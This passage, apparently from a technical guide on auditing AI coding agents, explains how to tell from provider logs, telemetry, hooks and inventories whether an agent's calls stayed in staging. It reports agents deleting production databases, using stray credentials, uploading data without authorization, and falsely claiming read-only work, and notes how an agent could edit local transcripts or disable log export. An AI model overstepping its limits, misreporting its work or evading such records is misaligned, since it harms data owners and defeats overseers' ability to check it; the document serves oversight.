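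Google's own services also sometimes act for users. Some record the original user and the job in a field called `serviceDelegationHistory`, but others don't. The log format also has a `callerAgent` field, which Google says is set when the caller is an agent. A reviewer should test whether the relevant service fills in this field before treating an empty value as evidence that no agent was involved.

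#### Kubernetes

In Kubernetes, "impersonation" means almost the opposite of what it means in RFC 8693. A caller signs in as itself and asks, in a request header, to act as someone else. If Kubernetes finds that the caller is allowed to do this, it applies the other identity's permissions. The sample audit event in Kubernetes' *User Impersonation* lists a service account as `user` and Jane Doe as `impersonatedUser`, so a reviewer can tell that software made the call with Jane's permissions.

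Until recently, permission to impersonate Jane covered everything she could do. Version 1.36 has a beta feature that limits impersonation to particular actions, such as listing containers in one part of the system. When a request uses this feature, the event also records the type of limited permission that applied. If Dana gives the agent her own credential, `user` contains her name and `impersonatedUser` is missing.

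Managed Kubernetes services can record impersonation differently. In Google's service, it appears in the authority selector field, according to *GKE API Request Impersonating Privileged Identity*, a detection rule from the security software company Elastic. Google warns that a value in this field does not mean that the caller was allowed to use that authority, so a reviewer also has to check the outcome to tell a refused attempt from a successful one.

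### When the agent uses a credential it found

All of these fields describe the credential's history, so they can mislead a reviewer when an agent uses a credential that belongs to someone else. Suppose Dana's agent did use the old production token from the repository. The token belongs to a service account called release-bot, and the company's account list names Marek, who wrote the release script, as its owner. The production log would correctly record release-bot's credential, but an investigator who looked up the account would wrongly identify Marek as the caller. The PocketOS deletion posed the same problem, since the agent used a token that Crane had created for another purpose.

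A more detailed token can make a misattribution more convincing. If the agent had found and used a bearer token with "act" set to "release-agent/run-1804", the log would have attributed the call to that specific run, which did not make it.

The reviewer should start with the exact credential. Google's log can include the key's name, and CloudTrail has a field for the access key's identifier, although AWS warns that it may be missing or empty. With the identifier, the reviewer can search for copies of the credential. A token in a repository was available to everyone who could read the repository and to every agent that worked on a copy of it, so this search shows only which people and agents could have made the call.

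To narrow the list, the reviewer needs to know where the call came from, which process made it and when. The combined records might show this:

| Time (UTC) | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:41:09.120 | Transcript | The agent opens `scripts/release.env`, which contains the token |
| 14:41:15.803 | Harness | Tool call 112 starts a shell as process 6034 on sandbox-17 |
| 14:41:16.011 | Sandbox network log | Process 6041, which process 6034 started, connects to production |
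| 14:41:16.240 | Production log | release-bot reads the layout of the reservations table; source address 198.51.100.24 |

If 198.51.100.24 is sandbox-17's outgoing address and no other process there connected to production around that time, the reviewer can attribute the call to run-2291 with confidence. The transcript alone would not justify this, because an agent can open a file without using a token from it. A reviewer who had only the production log would attribute the call to Marek.

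Each piece of evidence has weaknesses. When many sandboxes share one outgoing address, the address identifies the group but not the individual sandbox. For some internal calls, Google Cloud replaces the address with "private" or "gce-internal-ip". Kubernetes can list several addresses for one request, but its *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)* warns that the client can set all but the last to any value. The last address may belong to an intermediate server. Both providers also record a user agent, a short description of the calling program, but the caller supplies it and can falsify it.

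Without the sandbox's network log, the reviewer would have only an address and a time. If four agents shared that address and all had copies of the repository, any of them could have made the call. The evidence would prove that somebody used the token in production, but the verdict for each of the four runs would remain "undetermined" unless other records ruled that run out. The reviewer should also check whether the old release script still runs on a schedule somewhere, because a forgotten job is a more ordinary explanation than an agent using a stray token.

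An agent could add a step to the trail by exchanging the token it found for a new one. Jones and colleagues warn that if an authorization server does not authenticate the client that asks for an exchange, anyone with a stolen token can use it to obtain others. The production log might then contain the identifier of a token that nobody stored in the repository. A reviewer would look in the authorization server's records for the connection between the two tokens.

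Some systems tie a token to a cryptographic key and require the caller to prove that it has the key. McGuinness wants his proposal to work with two such methods. Under either method, a token copied from a file doesn't work without its key, so a successful call is better evidence of who made it, unless the developer stored the key in the same folder as the token.

### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro outage

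Finding the process that made a call does not settle who authorised it or who is to blame. A public disagreement about Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, shows how easily people confuse these questions. On 19 February 2026 the Financial Times, citing anonymous Amazon insiders, reported that employees using Kiro and another of the company's AI tools, Amazon Q, had triggered at least two production outages in recent months. According to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, one of the insiders said that a Kiro agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

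Amazon disputed parts of this the next day. It said there had been only one outage, in December 2025, which affected AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions. It blamed "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and argued that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or with manual work. TechTarget noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that an agent had deleted a production environment.

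The two sides disagree about the number of outages, but not about who acted. The newspaper's source said that the agent chose to delete the environment. "User error" is a judgement about fault, and it could be true even if an agent sent every command. An investigator inside Amazon could check who acted by matching the deletion in the provider log with the agent's transcript. The public has only an anonymous account and a company statement that doesn't say who acted.

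The deletion was authorised in the technical sense that the system permitted it. Amazon said that a role was misconfigured, which presumably means that the role allowed more than anyone had intended. In the ordinary sense, the deletion was authorised only if a person with the right to decide agreed to it. Surapani and colleagues draw a similar distinction, writing that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack delegated authority for a specific request. To tell which kind of authorisation existed, an investigator would need the role's permissions at the time, the task that the engineer set and any approval of the deletion. Amazon said that it had since introduced mandatory peer review for production access, which suggests that no second person had to approve such access before.

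People decide who is responsible after they have these facts. Amazon's comparison with manual work is fair as far as permissions go, since an engineer with the same role could also have deleted the environment. But an engineer might not have chosen to, so the choice of tool may still have mattered. The comparison also doesn't show that the user was mainly at fault. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally should not be able to run commands in production at all, with or without AI. On her view, much of the responsibility would lie with whoever gave engineers that access. CloudTrail could show which role was used for the deletion, but Amazon would still have to decide how much an engineer should have checked before letting an agent use that role.

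## Establishing which environment a call reached

Dana's agent is allowed to change staging but not to read or change production, so a reviewer who has identified the caller still has to find out which environment the call reached. The reviewer can start with the command in the transcript, which often gives the right answer but records only what the agent typed.

### Why the command is not enough

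Some commands don't name the environment they act on. One of them, `terraform destroy`, deleted a live database on 26 February 2026, as the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. Grigorev was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and lists the ones it manages in a state file. He had moved to a new computer without that file, so Terraform began to create duplicates of existing resources. He asked the agent to delete the duplicates, then copied over his old Terraform folder to help it tell them apart. The agent unpacked the folder, which replaced the current state file with one that listed his online course platform, and ran `terraform destroy`. The command deleted the platform's database, network and load balancers. AWS restored the database a day later. Fortune (2026) also traced the loss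 to a setup mistake on a new laptop, but probably relied on Grigorev's account.

The command would have been the same two words with either state file. To find out what it deleted, a reviewer would need a copy of the state file from when the command ran or, better, the provider's log. AWS's log, CloudTrail, captures the creation, modification and deletion of resources by default, according to the AWS security guidance page *WKLD.07*.

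Other commands do contain a name, but the system they reach depends on how someone has configured that name. Two systems can also share a name. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a security test in which a fictional target had the same name as a real website.

A command can also start a program that makes its own calls. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) recorded coding agents' network traffic and system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system. In one benchmark task, an agent had to find invented references in a bibliography. Its transcript contained a short piece of code as a single action, but the system-level record showed that the code had connected 35 times to Crossref, a register of scholarly publications, to look up seven titles. Those connections were harmless, but the transcript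 would have been just as brief if the code had contacted a production database.

### From a name to a resource

The sample record for Dana's repair script gives the destination as "database bookings, staging account". Suppose the harness took that from the name in the command, `db.staging.internal`. The name leads to a proxy, a server that accepts database connections and forwards them. Last month a colleague set the proxy to forward connections for `bookings` to production during a load test, using a production login stored in the proxy, and forgot to change it back. The logs would contain these entries:

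| Step | Entry | Where a reviewer finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Name to address | `db.staging.internal` resolves to 10.20.0.40 | Name-lookup log |
| Address to connection | sandbox-17 connects to 10.20.0.40, port 5432 | Network flow log |
| Connection to server | The proxy forwards the session to 10.30.4.17 | Proxy log |
| Server to account | 10.30.4.17 belongs to cluster bookings-7c1 in account 444455556666 | Cloud provider's configuration history |
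| Account to resource | The cluster alters the table `reservations` in `bookings` | Database log |

The first two entries look like a normal call to staging, so a reviewer who read only those would pass it. The agent did what Dana had approved, but the script altered a production table, so the call crossed from staging into production.

The name-lookup log also has gaps. According to AWS's *Resolver query logging*, it records the name, the address in the reply and the machine that sent the query, but only for unique queries. The resolver adds no entry when it can answer from its cache, so a reviewer has to search for an earlier lookup. An agent can also connect to a numeric address without looking up a name. A missing entry therefore does not prove that no connection took place. AWS also notes that if a name is an alias and the lookup passes through several forwarding endpoints, the log contains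 only the last endpoint.

A network flow log typically lists the two addresses, the ports, the time and the amount of data, but not the request. Bühler and colleagues used a network log to turn the addresses in their system-call records back into host names. This is useful when a script contacts a host whose name nobody typed.

If the provider's log records the account and the resource, the reviewer can start from the bottom of the table. The earlier steps matter when that log is missing, or when nobody yet knows which account's log to search.

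### An inventory that the agent cannot edit

The number 444455556666 does not reveal that the account is production. For that, the reviewer needs an inventory, a list that assigns each account, project, cluster or database to an environment. Dana's company might keep this one:

| Identifier | Environment | Valid from | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|
| account 111122223333 | staging | 2025-01-10 | |
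| account 444455556666 | production | 2025-01-10 | |
| cluster reports-2b8 | staging | 2026-03-02 | 2026-09-20 |
| cluster reports-2b8 | production | 2026-09-20 | |

The dates matter because environments change. The team promoted reports-2b8 to production on 20 September, so an agent that deleted a table there on the 18th was working in staging. A reviewer who used today's list would wrongly report that the agent had crossed into production. The inventory must also keep entries for resources that no longer exist. After the PocketOS deletion, a list of the company's current volumes might not have included the deleted one.

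The agent must not be able to change the inventory. A file in the repository where the agent works is therefore unsuitable, as are labels on cloud resources if the agent's role can edit them. A separate job can build the inventory from the provider's account records and store it where the agent's credentials do not work.

Separate accounts keep the inventory short because one entry covers everything in an account. Grigorev had put two projects into one Terraform setup, against the agent's advice, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. A reviewer could not have told from the account number which project a resource belonged to, so the inventory would have needed an entry for each resource.

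With an inventory and a written boundary, a reviewer or a program can apply this rule to each call:

```text
judge(call, run):
    id        = most specific resource identifier in the receiving system's log
    operation = operation in the same log entry

    if id or operation is missing:        return UNKNOWN
    if the run has no written boundary:   return UNKNOWN

    environments = inventory.lookup(id, at = call.time)
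    if environments is empty:             return UNKNOWN

    answers = [run.boundary.permits(e, operation) for e in environments]
    if every answer is yes:               return PERMITTED
    if every answer is no:                return FORBIDDEN
    return UNKNOWN
```

The boundary lists what the run may do in each environment, and anything it leaves out counts as "no". The last line applies when several environments share a resource and the boundary permits the operation in one but forbids it in another. A result of "forbidden" does not establish that the run crossed the boundary, because the receiving system may have refused the call.

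"Unknown" should not count as permitted, even though most unmatched calls will turn out to be harmless. The calls that fail to match are the ones nobody planned for, such as a request to a forgotten account or a database someone created last week. An agent that finds a stray credential is likely to end up in such a place. Counting unknowns as permitted would also reward poor record-keeping, because deleting a line from the inventory would turn a forbidden call into a permitted one.

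Counting every unknown as forbidden produces false alarms, because agents contact documentation sites, search engines and package registries all day. Reviewers who receive hundreds of false alarms stop reading them. Bühler and colleagues add a host to their allowed list when a task legitimately needs it. Their security rules raised no false alarms across 50 runs, though a company's tasks probably change more than a benchmark's. A team can treat its unknowns the same way, adding an inventory entry for each one it identifies.

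### Why the rule includes the operation

Reading a table and deleting it are different operations on the same target. Many companies would let an agent read production error logs while it investigates a fault, but would not let it change anything in production. Surapani and colleagues therefore describe a call by its operation, arguments and permitted scope as well as its target. They treat even low-risk reads as calls that need authorization.

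A request's address may not reveal the operation. Railway's GraphQL API receives its requests at one web address, and the PocketOS agent sent a POST request there with `volumeDelete` in the body. GraphQL APIs commonly use POST for reading as well. If a proxy log records only the address and method, a reviewer can't tell a deletion from a request to list volumes.

CloudTrail lets customers separate read-only events from those that change, or might change, a resource. This helps find damage, but reads can also do harm. An agent that downloads a customer database or fetches a production password for later use has made only read requests.

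Permission to read from a site also differs from permission to send data to it. Bühler and colleagues describe a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. An agent had already retrieved the right data, then uploaded it without authorization to a public paste service solely to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. A rule that listed permitted hosts but not permitted operations could have allowed the upload as ordinary browsing.

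### Shared interfaces, storage and addresses

Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's API treats "production" and "staging" the same. Requests to both environments go to one address, so name lookups and flow logs can't distinguish them. A reviewer would need an inventory that lists individual volumes to interpret the volume identifier in the PocketOS request. In the explanation Crane published, the agent wrote that it had not checked whether the identifier was shared across environments.

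When storage is shared, a call can also affect resources it doesn't name, as happened with the PocketOS backups. Grigorev's automated snapshots were deleted along with his database, and he recovered the data only because AWS support found a copy that he could not see in his console. An inventory should therefore list which backups and services depend on each resource. If staging and production keep files in separate folders of one storage bucket, the file path is enough to resolve an unknown result. But if an agent deletes the whole bucket, the reviewer should treat the call as a deletion in production.

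When the two environments belong to different accounts, the reviewer also has to choose the right log. Google Cloud writes data-access entries to the project whose data the caller accessed, so a search of the staging project would miss a read of production files. On AWS, the caller's account and the owner's account can each log a request for a stored file, provided that each has set up logging for it. AWS's *Logging data events* states that an account logging a file it does not own records only its own requests for that file. If the staging team logs a production bucket, its log will therefore omit requests made by other accounts, including any that an agent made with a production token.

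Addresses can also repeat. Two private networks can use the same range, so 10.20.0.40 may be a proxy in one and a payroll server in the other. Cloud providers reassign public addresses when customers release them, and a container's address may pass to another container within minutes. A reviewer needs the address, the network and the time of the call, and should use a record of who held the address at that time, because looking it up today may give a different owner.

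### Encrypted traffic

Most web traffic is encrypted, so a network log made outside the agent's machine usually contains an address and perhaps a host name, but not the path, the resource or the operation. For the PocketOS deletion, such a log could have shown little more than a connection to Railway's API. Large hosting services also place many customers behind one address.

A company can route traffic through a proxy that decrypts each request, logs it and encrypts it again. It can also record requests on the agent's machine before encryption. *AgentLoupe* (2026) describes a tool that attaches probes to OpenSSL and BoringSSL, two widely used encryption libraries. The probes capture each request just before encryption and each response just after decryption. The tool also records system calls and gives related records a common identifier, so a reviewer can connect the text of a request with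 the process that sent it. *AgentSight* (2025) also combines the text of requests and responses with records of system calls.

These probes work only where somebody has attached them, so they could miss a program with its own encryption code. The captured text may also contain passwords and personal data. A decrypted request may still identify its target only by a string of letters and digits, as Railway's did, so the reviewer has to look it up in the inventory.

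### Permitted intermediaries

Many companies give agents no direct internet access but let them use a package mirror, an internal server that fetches software packages from a public registry and stores copies. The agent's network log then contains only the connection to the mirror, and the registry's log contains only the mirror's address. If twenty agents used the mirror in the same minute, a reviewer with both logs still cannot tell which agent caused a given request to the registry.

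The mirror's own log should pair each incoming request with the onward request it caused, so that reviewers can trace a call past the mirror. The same applies to any server that makes calls for an agent, including servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and outside services. Google Cloud's MCP servers can write audit logs, but customers have to turn them on.

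The inventory should label a mirror as an intermediary instead of placing it in staging. The rule would then return "unknown" until the reviewer had matched the onward request. A program could clear ordinary cases, such as a download of a package that the company has already approved. A mirror that accepts uploads, or that fetches any address a client supplies, needs closer attention because an agent could use it to reach almost anything.

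### Changes that reach production later

A run can affect production without ever connecting to it. Suppose that the proxy was set correctly after all and Dana's agent repaired the staging database. The agent then adds its script to the repository, and that night a deployment pipeline, which is a program that releases approved changes automatically, runs the script in production:

| Time (UTC) | Source | Entry |
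|---|---|---|
| 6 October, 15:20 | Repository | run-2291 proposes a change containing `repair_0042.sql` |
| 6 October, 16:05 | Repository | Dana approves the change and merges it |
| 7 October, 02:00 | Pipeline | Deployment 618 starts from the merged version |
| 7 October, 02:04 | Production database | release-pipeline alters the table `reservations` |

The production log identifies the pipeline's account but not the agent. To connect the deployment to the agent, the reviewer has to trace it to the version of the code it used, and then to the proposed change. Some ways of merging give the change a new version identifier, which can break this link. The repository's record of the merge should contain both the old and new identifiers. A hash of the script can also connect the deployment to the proposed change.

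Whether the deployment crossed the boundary depends on how the boundary is defined. It did if the rule forbade the run to affect production by any route, but few teams would want that rule, since they repair a migration in staging to release it. A more practical rule lets the agent propose changes and leaves the merge to a person. Under that rule, Dana's approval covers the deployment, provided the pipeline ran the script she reviewed.

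The deployment would be a crossing if the agent had instead merged its own change, or had edited the pipeline's settings so that a test job used the production database. Although the agent would have contacted only the repository, nobody would have decided to release anything.

Scheduled jobs and published packages can have effects after a run ends. In one incident that Anthropic reported, a package that a model uploaded to a public registry ran on 15 real systems. A reviewer should therefore list the changes that a run left behind and keep the review open until someone has deployed or discarded each one.

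### What providers leave unrecorded by default

The rule works only for calls that appear in a log. The three largest cloud providers record administrative changes automatically but leave out many data reads and writes. They treat these events separately because of their volume, and AWS and Google warn that recording them can cost extra.

| Provider | Recorded by default | Generally unrecorded until a customer turns it on | What a reviewer would miss |
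|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Creating, changing and deleting resources | Reading, writing and deleting files in S3 storage; running Lambda functions; changing items in DynamoDB tables; messages in SQS queues; reading blocks of disk snapshots | An agent downloads or deletes every file in a production bucket but leaves the bucket |
| Google Cloud | Changes to configuration and permissions; automatic system changes; refusals under security policies | Reading configuration; reading, creating or changing customers' data, except in BigQuery, a data-analysis service | An agent reads production files or looks through the settings of production services |
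| Microsoft Azure | Administrative changes, in the activity log | Operations inside a resource, in the resource logs | An agent reads a production password from Key Vault, Azure's store for secrets |

Microsoft states that Azure resource logs "aren't collected by default" and that a customer must create a diagnostic setting to collect them. The Key Vault example comes from *6.1.4 Ensure that Azure Monitor Resource Logging is Enabled for All Services*, a configuration check from the security software company Tenable.

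These defaults are worst when an agent crosses into production without causing visible damage. If Dana's agent used the old production token to copy customer files, nothing would stop working, and on a default AWS setup the log would not record the reads. It would record the deletion of the whole bucket, but not the deletion of individual files, even if the agent deleted all of them.

Logs can be incomplete even when logging is on, because customers can filter them. On AWS, a team may log only changes, or only certain buckets, to save money, so a reviewer has to check which filters applied on the day of the run. Google's *Enable Data Access audit logs* explains that administrators enable logging by service and type of permission, so logging can be on for one service and off for another. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* says that resources open to the public generate no audit logs.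 It also warns that when Google refuses a read for lack of permission, Google may hide the caller's email address in the log entry unless the caller is a service account.

A reviewer can also miss calls by searching in the wrong place or without the necessary permissions. CloudTrail's Event history page never includes reads and writes of individual S3 files, even after a customer has enabled logging for them. AWS's *Why don't Amazon S3 object-level API actions appear* tells customers to query the stored logs instead. In Google Cloud, a person with only the basic Logs Viewer role cannot see data-access entries in the default storage location, so they would find no reads of production data there even if an agent had made them.

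## Where the records come from and what each source can miss

Even a complete provider log begins only when a request reaches the provider. A reviewer needs records made closer to the agent to find out what led to the request and what else the agent did. The harness produces a transcript and telemetry, which is data that a program exports about its own activity. Some harnesses also offer hooks, which are points in a run where the harness starts an outside program that can log the event. After leaving the harness, the agent's calls may have to pass through a gateway, a service that can record, allow or refuse them. The other sources are network logs and provider logs.

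| Source | What it shows | What it misses | Could the agent alter or bypass it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Messages, stated reasoning, tool calls and their results | Calls that a script makes on its own; the resource behind a name | It could alter a transcript stored on the machine where it runs commands |
| Harness telemetry and hooks | Each tool call, its time, the user and the access decision | Calls that a script makes on its own; usually the reasoning; sometimes the text of the command | It could edit a local log, or switch off recording if no administrator has locked the settings |
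| Gateway | Each request sent through it, the rule that applied and the decision | Requests that take another route | It could bypass the gateway if the network allows direct connections |
| Network log | Which machine connected to which address, including connections that scripts made | Usually the operation and the resource; the reason for the connection | It could not alter a log made outside its machine, but a permitted intermediary can hide the final destination |
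| Provider log | The credential's identity, the operation, the resource and the outcome | The task and the reasoning; data reads and writes, unless a customer turned on logging for them | Only if its credential can change the logging settings or delete the logs |

The sources closest to the agent contain the most about its purpose, but the agent can also change them most easily. Nobody has reported an agent altering its records in any of the incidents described so far, but a reviewer who relies on one source still needs to know whether the agent could have altered it.

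### Why an agent's account is not proof

In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a live database during a test by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. According to Fortune, the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and a freeze on all changes was in force. The agent reported to Lemkin that it had run unauthorised commands and that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work.

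Lemkin then recovered the data manually. Fortune does not say whether he used the rollback function or another method, but he would have given up on recoverable data if he had taken the agent's answer as final. The agent's admission was accurate, as Replit's chief executive confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data. Lemkin could not have told from the wording alone which of the two statements to trust. That took the recovery attempt and the company's confirmation.

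A second case shows how to check an agent's account against other evidence. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes how the company, which sells blogging software, investigated the loss of its own production data. The investigators began with the database, which runs on PostgreSQL:

- The table in which Prisma lists the changes it has applied was missing.
- PostgreSQL had no estimate of the number of rows in the main tables, as is normal for tables that somebody has just created.
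- Its counters showed almost no deleted rows.
- A separate group of tables, which Prisma did not manage, was intact.

Together these facts suggested that somebody had used Prisma to drop and rebuild the tables. The company's automated pipeline ran only two Prisma commands, and neither could have dropped the tables. The cloud provider's audit logs recorded no restore or maintenance work during that period. The investigators then found production credentials in a leftover file on a developer's machine, in a copy of the repository where Claude Code had been working.

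That machine held nearly 2,000 transcripts. One contained a Prisma comparison command that named the production database as both the target and the shadow database, the same mistake as in the Reddit case that Antipov retold. Seconds earlier the agent had written, "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes." Afterwards it reported that production was healthy and it had changed nothing. A reviewer who read only the agent's messages would have cleared the run.

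The transcript recorded the command at 14:32:39 UTC, and the oldest user account in the rebuilt database was created 72 seconds later, at 14:33:51. The account shows that the wipe happened before then, but not which command caused it, so Wisp goes slightly too far in treating the match as certain proof. The case against this command is convincing because the time, the command's known effect, the credentials and the state of the tables are all consistent with it.

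The transcript, which Wisp calls "immutable", was an ordinary file in the developer's home directory that the agent's own shell could probably have edited. The investigators were also lucky to find it. Their search terms included "db push" and "migrate reset" but not "migrate diff", the command that did the damage, so the file presumably matched on another term. The command referred to the database only by the variable `$PROD`, so a search for the production address might have missed it too.

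### Why the stated reasoning is still worth keeping

The agent's false statements still helped Wisp, because they suggested that the agent had misunderstood a Prisma option rather than knowingly destroyed data. A read-only database login would keep such a misunderstanding from doing damage.

The reasoning an agent writes before it runs a command is better evidence of intent than an explanation it gives afterwards, because the agent does not yet know the outcome and nobody has accused it of wrongdoing. That reasoning can still be incomplete or wrong, and it can mislead an automated monitor as easily as it can mislead a person.

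Stated reasoning can also help a reviewer decide where to look. Suppose Dana's agent had written that the staging login was failing and that the release script might contain one that worked. That statement would lead the reviewer to `scripts/release.env`, and from there to the production log's entries for release-bot in the following minutes, though it would not prove that the agent used the old production token. Without it, the reviewer might not think of release-bot. However, a statement that a run was "all read-only" is no reason to stop searching.

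### What Claude Code exports

Transcripts often stay on the machine where the agent ran, so a company with many developers needs records it can collect in one place. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can export metrics (running totals), log events for individual actions, and traces (in beta) that link those actions.

The two most important log events for an audit are `tool_decision`, which Claude Code writes when a person or a rule accepts or rejects a call, and `tool_result`, which it writes when the tool finishes. Both events carry the same identifier for the call. A rejected call has only a `tool_decision` event. If an accepted call has no `tool_result` event, the reviewer should check the provider's log.

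By default, the events leave out most of the content:

| Question | Default export | With the relevant setting on |
|---|---|---|
| Which shell command did the agent run? | The tool's name, "Bash", with the duration and sizes | The full command |
| Which MCP tool did it call? | "mcp_tool", if the user configured the server | The server, the tool and the arguments |
| What did the user ask for? | The length of the prompt | The text of the prompt |
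| What did the model reply? | The length of the reply | The text, up to 60 KB |

The default export therefore records too little for an audit, but the detailed settings also leave things out. Claude Code truncates each argument in the `tool_input` field at 512 characters, so if Dana's agent wrote a long repair script to a file, the field would contain only the beginning of the script. The reply event omits the model's thinking, even when logging of reply text is turned on.

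The `tool_decision` event includes the source of each decision, but the value "config" covers several sources. Anthropic lists company policy, the user's own rules, an earlier approval in the same session and tools that are always safe, and says the event does not show which applied. If Dana chose "don't ask again" for a command, her choice would appear once, and later calls in an interactive session would appear as "config". A reviewer could not tell those later calls from calls that company policy allowed.

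When a developer starts a session, the events attribute every command to that developer, because Claude Code does not use a separate service account. But if Claude Code connects with a plain API key or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, the events identify only the installation and the session unless an administrator adds a name.

The agent cannot easily change events that have already reached a collector on another machine, but it may be able to stop new ones from being sent. A settings file in the repository can turn off the export, and since coding agents edit repository files, an agent could in principle turn it off for the next session. This does not work if the developer's environment already sets that option or an administrator has locked it in the managed settings, which take priority over the repository's.

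### OpenTelemetry's common names

Claude Code sends its events in OpenTelemetry's format but uses many field names of its own, so a company with several coding agents has to translate between their field names. OpenTelemetry has been developing common names. Its *Gen AI* lists fields for the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the tool's name, and the call's identifier, arguments and result. It warns that arguments and results may contain sensitive information.

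Nothing in that list identifies the credential a tool used or the resource its call reached. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for servers and databases, but they appear in a trace only if the calling program supplies them. A team that adopts the common names still has to add fields for the credential and the resource, the two that matter most for deciding whether a run stayed in staging.

The names are also still changing. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not officially released them there as of 21 August. The database company Greptime (2026) lists earlier changes: version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, version 1.39 added names for MCP, and version 1.41 required the tool's name in the title of each tool entry. A saved search that relies on an old name will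 find nothing in records from newer software.

### How Elastic collects records from Cursor

Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the company records its own developers' use of Cursor through hooks. Hooks let Cursor start an outside program when a session begins, before and after a shell command, before it reads a file, after it edits one, and at several other points. Elastic wrote a script of about 280 lines that adds one line to a local log for each event. Monitoring software already on the machines sends those lines to a central store. In two months, the company collected more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users.

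The agents read files about four times as often as they ran shell commands. Records of these reads are useful for a boundary review because they would include an entry if an agent opened a file with a production token. But agents constantly read such files to find connection settings, so Elastic recommends comparing each machine with its usual pattern. If a machine normally has four such reads a day, twenty in an hour outside the project's folder deserve attention. This comparison would not have caught the PocketOS agent if it had opened only the one file. A search by file path can also miss a file that an agent opened with a shell command such as `cat`, because the path is recorded as part of the command's text.

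Elastic had two problems during deployment. Cursor splits the path of a hook script at each space, so a script in a folder called "Application Support" never ran, and no error appeared. Cursor also reads its hook settings only when it starts, so the deployment tool reported success on every machine, but no records arrived until Elastic began prompting developers to restart Cursor.

Elastic used a different method for the Linux machines because it had no tool for managing them centrally. Cursor's administration console can send a hook command to every user in a company's account, but it can't send files. Elastic therefore put the whole script in the command, which installs the script if it is missing or out of date. The command does not reach developers who sign in to Cursor with a personal account.

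A developer with administrator rights can also remove the hooks or edit the script. On macOS, the local log's owner can edit it until the monitoring software has sent it, and an agent running under the developer's account presumably could too. Elastic looks for machines that remain active but stop sending events, and recommends comparing the records with a separate inventory of machines that have Cursor installed. It chose not to collect prompts or replies, which reassured its developers but left the agent's stated reasoning out of these records.

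### What "ran script.sh" leaves out

Suppose that Dana's agent writes the following script and runs it with the command `./script.sh`:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
source scripts/release.env
psql "$DATABASE_URL" -f repair_0042.sql
curl -s https://files.example.net/fix.sh | bash
```

The first command loads the settings in `release.env`, which in this example include a production database address and login. The second changes that database. The third downloads another script and runs it. The hook's entry, shortened, would be:

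```json
{
  "timestamp": "2026-10-06T14:52:10Z",
  "hook_event_name": "beforeShellExecution",
  "command": "./script.sh"
}
```

The hook fires when the agent requests a command through the harness. The harness passes `./script.sh` to a shell, and the operating system then starts `psql`, `curl` and a second copy of `bash` without going through the harness, so no further hook fires until the script has finished. The entry written then may include the script's duration, but a script can finish without printing anything about what it did.

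A saved copy of the script would help, because the reviewer could see that it called `psql` and `curl`. It would not show the value of `DATABASE_URL` at the time or the contents of `fix.sh`, which its owner may since have changed. The remaining evidence has to come from elsewhere:

| Step | Hook log | Network log | Provider log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load `release.env` | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
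| Change the database | Nothing | A connection to the database's address | The login and the change, if the database logs them |
| Download `fix.sh` | Nothing | A connection to the download site | Nothing in the company's own logs |
| Run `fix.sh` | Nothing | Any connections that it makes | Any logged requests that it makes |

No source in the table shows the script opening `release.env`. A record of system calls, like the one Bühler and colleagues made, could show it. When tracing is on, Claude Code passes its trace identifier to the shell, but not the address of the company's collector. Programs that add entries to the trace therefore need their own settings to send those entries.

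### Recording a call before it runs

A program that records a call before it runs can also refuse the call or hold it for a person to check. Even a perfect record written afterwards comes too late to prevent damage such as PocketOS's loss of its production volume, which took nine seconds by Crane's count.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of one such program, Aegis, which members of the same group built. Aegis intercepts each tool call after the model requests it and before any software carries it out. It searches the arguments for signs of risk, applies the company's rules and returns one of three decisions: allow, block or pending, which means a person must decide. It records each decision.

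Across 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A developer would not notice this, because a model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks its builders had prepared and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Because the builders ran the tests themselves on examples they chose, the results are good evidence that checking first is fast enough, but weaker evidence of how many dangerous calls Aegis would catch in ordinary work.

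Writing a rule that catches the dangerous call is harder than checking calls in time, since nine seconds is about a thousand times as long as the median check. The PocketOS request contained the word `volumeDelete`, so a rule that held every volume deletion for approval would have stopped it. In Wisp's case, a rule based on the destructive commands that the investigators later searched for would have let `migrate diff` through, because that command is normally used only to compare. The command `./script.sh` contains nothing that would mark it as dangerous.

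A gateway can close part of this gap if it holds the production credential and the network blocks every direct connection to production. A script then has to send any change to the production database through the gateway, which records the actual operation. If the agent finds another production credential, the network rule still keeps it from connecting directly. Without that rule, the gateway misses any calls the agent makes directly to production.

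A team also has to decide what happens when the recorder fails. Elastic's script approves each command before writing to the log, so that a full disk or a programming error never holds up a developer. This means a command can run without being logged, even though the hook fires first. Cursor's `failClosed` setting blocks the action if the hook fails, but to guarantee a record, the script would also have to save its entry before approving the command. Blocking every command whenever the recorder fails would be hard to justify in staging. For deletions and calls to production, a short interruption is usually less harmful than a missing record.

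### What makes a record good enough to judge

Nian and colleagues define five conditions that a record must meet before anyone can reach a defensible verdict from it:

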